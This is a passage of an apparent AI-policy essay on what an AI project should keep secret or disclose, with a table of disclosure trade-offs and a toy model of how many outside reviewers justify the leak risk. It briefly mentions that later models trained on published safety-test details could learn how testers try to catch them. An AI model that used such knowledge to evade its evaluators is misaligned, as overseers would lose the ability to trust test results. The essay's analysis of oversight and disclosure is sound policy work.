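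Bostrom also gives a good reason to let outsiders in. Secrecy stops them from making the AI either safer or more capable, but he suggests that it hurts safety more. A team that exaggerates what its AI can do finds out fairly quickly, because people try to use it. It can fool itself about safety for much longer, so safety work has more need of people who don't share the team's assumptions. Outsiders may also care relatively more about safety, which benefits everyone, than about one developer's success. Bostrom presents these arguments as plausible, without measurements, and calls his conclusions tentative.

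Some findings are dangerous to publish, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards, or the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld in December 2026. Published details of safety tests may also end up in the training data of later models, which could learn how testers try to catch them.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* favors publishing almost everything but acknowledges that companies might avoid testing for misbehavior if they could not hide embarrassing results. Confidential reports to auditors would reduce that pressure. But a company may be tempted to develop AI whose reasoning people cannot read if this gives it an advantage over competitors. That temptation would mostly disappear if every competitor could see and copy the work immediately.

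### Which information should stay secret?

A project can publish some things and protect others, and the costs and benefits differ a lot:

| Information | What disclosure gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone can study the model in full | Anyone can run it without safeguards, and nobody can recall it |
| Training methods | Outsiders can spot dangerous practices and hidden loyalties | Competitors and secret projects catch up |
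| Capabilities | Governments and the public can prepare | Competitors learn what is possible and may find it easier to raise money |
| Incidents | Other developers can look for the same fault | Attackers may learn about a weakness before anyone fixes it |
| Safety arguments | More people can look for a mistaken assumption | Usually little, unless the argument reveals methods or weaknesses |

The case for protecting the weights of a dangerous model is strong, and even Kokotajlo accepts it.

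The hardest question is whether to publish training methods. Kokotajlo's 2025 recommendations did not include publishing them in full. Plan A does, but only as part of its agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* concedes that published methods would probably leak to covert projects. Its main answer is that the agreement would limit how many new methods anyone discovers. It recommends openness because the AI Futures Project worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with Plan A in place.

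A government that published its methods without such an agreement would help its rivals and get none of this protection. It would probably do better to show the methods to a limited number of cleared reviewers and let them discuss the methods with one another.

Bostrom thinks disclosing capabilities has mixed effects. People outside the project could plan ahead, but competitors might speed up. Disclosure would also show a government when to take over a leading company, though this no longer matters once the government runs the project. A test score reveals much less about how to build a model than a description of its training does. A state project could therefore publish its overall results and withhold the details of its tests on hacking and biological weapons.

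Developers can avoid most of the problem with disclosing incidents by fixing the fault and warning others who may have it before they publish. Disclosure can also embarrass the developer, but that isn't a good reason for secrecy.

The case for disclosure is strongest for safety arguments. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it does not reveal too much else. Kokotajlo says that publishing a safety case would do little to help China build AI faster. A good safety case might depend on training details that the developer would withhold, so the published version could have gaps. Readers could still check whether the conclusion followed from the rest, and whether the developer had tested its main assumptions.

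Stix and colleagues propose a more cautious approach, in which companies would share their internal models' capabilities, test results and safety measures with a few selected recipients, such as cleared staff and government agencies. This would be a real improvement for a private company, because the agencies are outsiders. In a state project, the agencies might be the developers, so the recipients would have to include another body, such as a congressional committee or an independent board.

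### How many reviewers are worth the risk?

Every additional reviewer might find a fault and might also leak a secret. A simple model shows how these two chances grow, though its numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that an AI has one serious fault. Each reviewer has a 2% chance of finding it and a 0.05% chance of causing a damaging leak, independently of the others. With n reviewers,

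chance of finding the fault = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

chance of a leak = 1 − 0.9995ⁿ

| Reviewers | Chance of finding the fault | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 29% | 0.8% |
| 30 | 45% | 1.5% |
| 70 | 76% | 3.4% |
| 187 | 98% | 8.9% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 14% |

The first few dozen reviewers make a large difference. Later ones mostly look for a fault that somebody has already found, while the chance of a leak keeps rising almost in proportion to their number. If n people are already reviewing the AI, one more adds 0.02 × 0.98ⁿ to the chance of finding the fault and 0.0005 × 0.9995ⁿ to the chance of a leak. Let c be the harm from a leak divided by the harm from missing the fault. Another reviewer stops being worthwhile when

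0.02 × 0.98ⁿ = c × 0.0005 × 0.9995ⁿ,

which gives

n ≈ ln(40/c) / 0.0197.

If a leak and a missed fault are equally harmful, the project should stop adding reviewers at about 187. That number falls to about 70 if a leak is ten times as harmful, and rises to about 304 if a missed fault is ten times as harmful. Once a leak is 40 times as harmful, even the first reviewer is not worth the risk. Two people who agree about how good and trustworthy the reviewers are could therefore still disagree completely about secrecy, because one mainly fears theft and the other mainly fears losing control of the AI.

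Even 70 is far more than the 17 reviewers in the earlier midpoint estimate. On these numbers, a secret American program would run out of reviewers long before the risk of leaks became a good reason to stop admitting them.

AI safety researchers often read the same papers and use the same tools, so it is too generous to assume that reviewers work independently. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the fault is of a kind none of them would notice. Then 30 reviewers find it only 32% of the time, and no number of similar reviewers can raise the chance above 70%. The stopping points fall from 187 reviewers to about 169, and from 70 to about 52. After 169 similar reviewers, adding one person with a different background who could notice what the others miss would raise the chance of finding the fault about 14 times as much as adding another similar reviewer. A project with few places for reviewers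 should therefore choose people with varied backgrounds, even if some of them know less about AI.

The model also leaves out the project's own staff, who can leak too. If 1,000 employees each have the same 0.05% chance of leaking, the project has a 39% chance of a leak, and 30 reviewers raise it to only 40%. In a discussion of *Model access for third parties*, one commenter argued that companies could probably admit, say, a fifth as many outsiders as they have employees with access, with little extra risk. Here that would mean 200 outsiders and a 45% chance of a leak, a noticeable increase but much smaller than the risk from the staff. With the employees included, the stopping points in the original model rise to about 213 and 96. These figures hold only if a reviewer sees about as much as an ordinary employee. Someone who could look into every compartment would be a much better target for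 a spy.

At the same leak rate, the probability that at least one of Kokotajlo's 10,000 researchers would leak is above 99%. His proposal can work only if the project gives them nothing it must keep secret. They could send prompts to the model and publish strange answers, but only a much smaller group could examine the weights.
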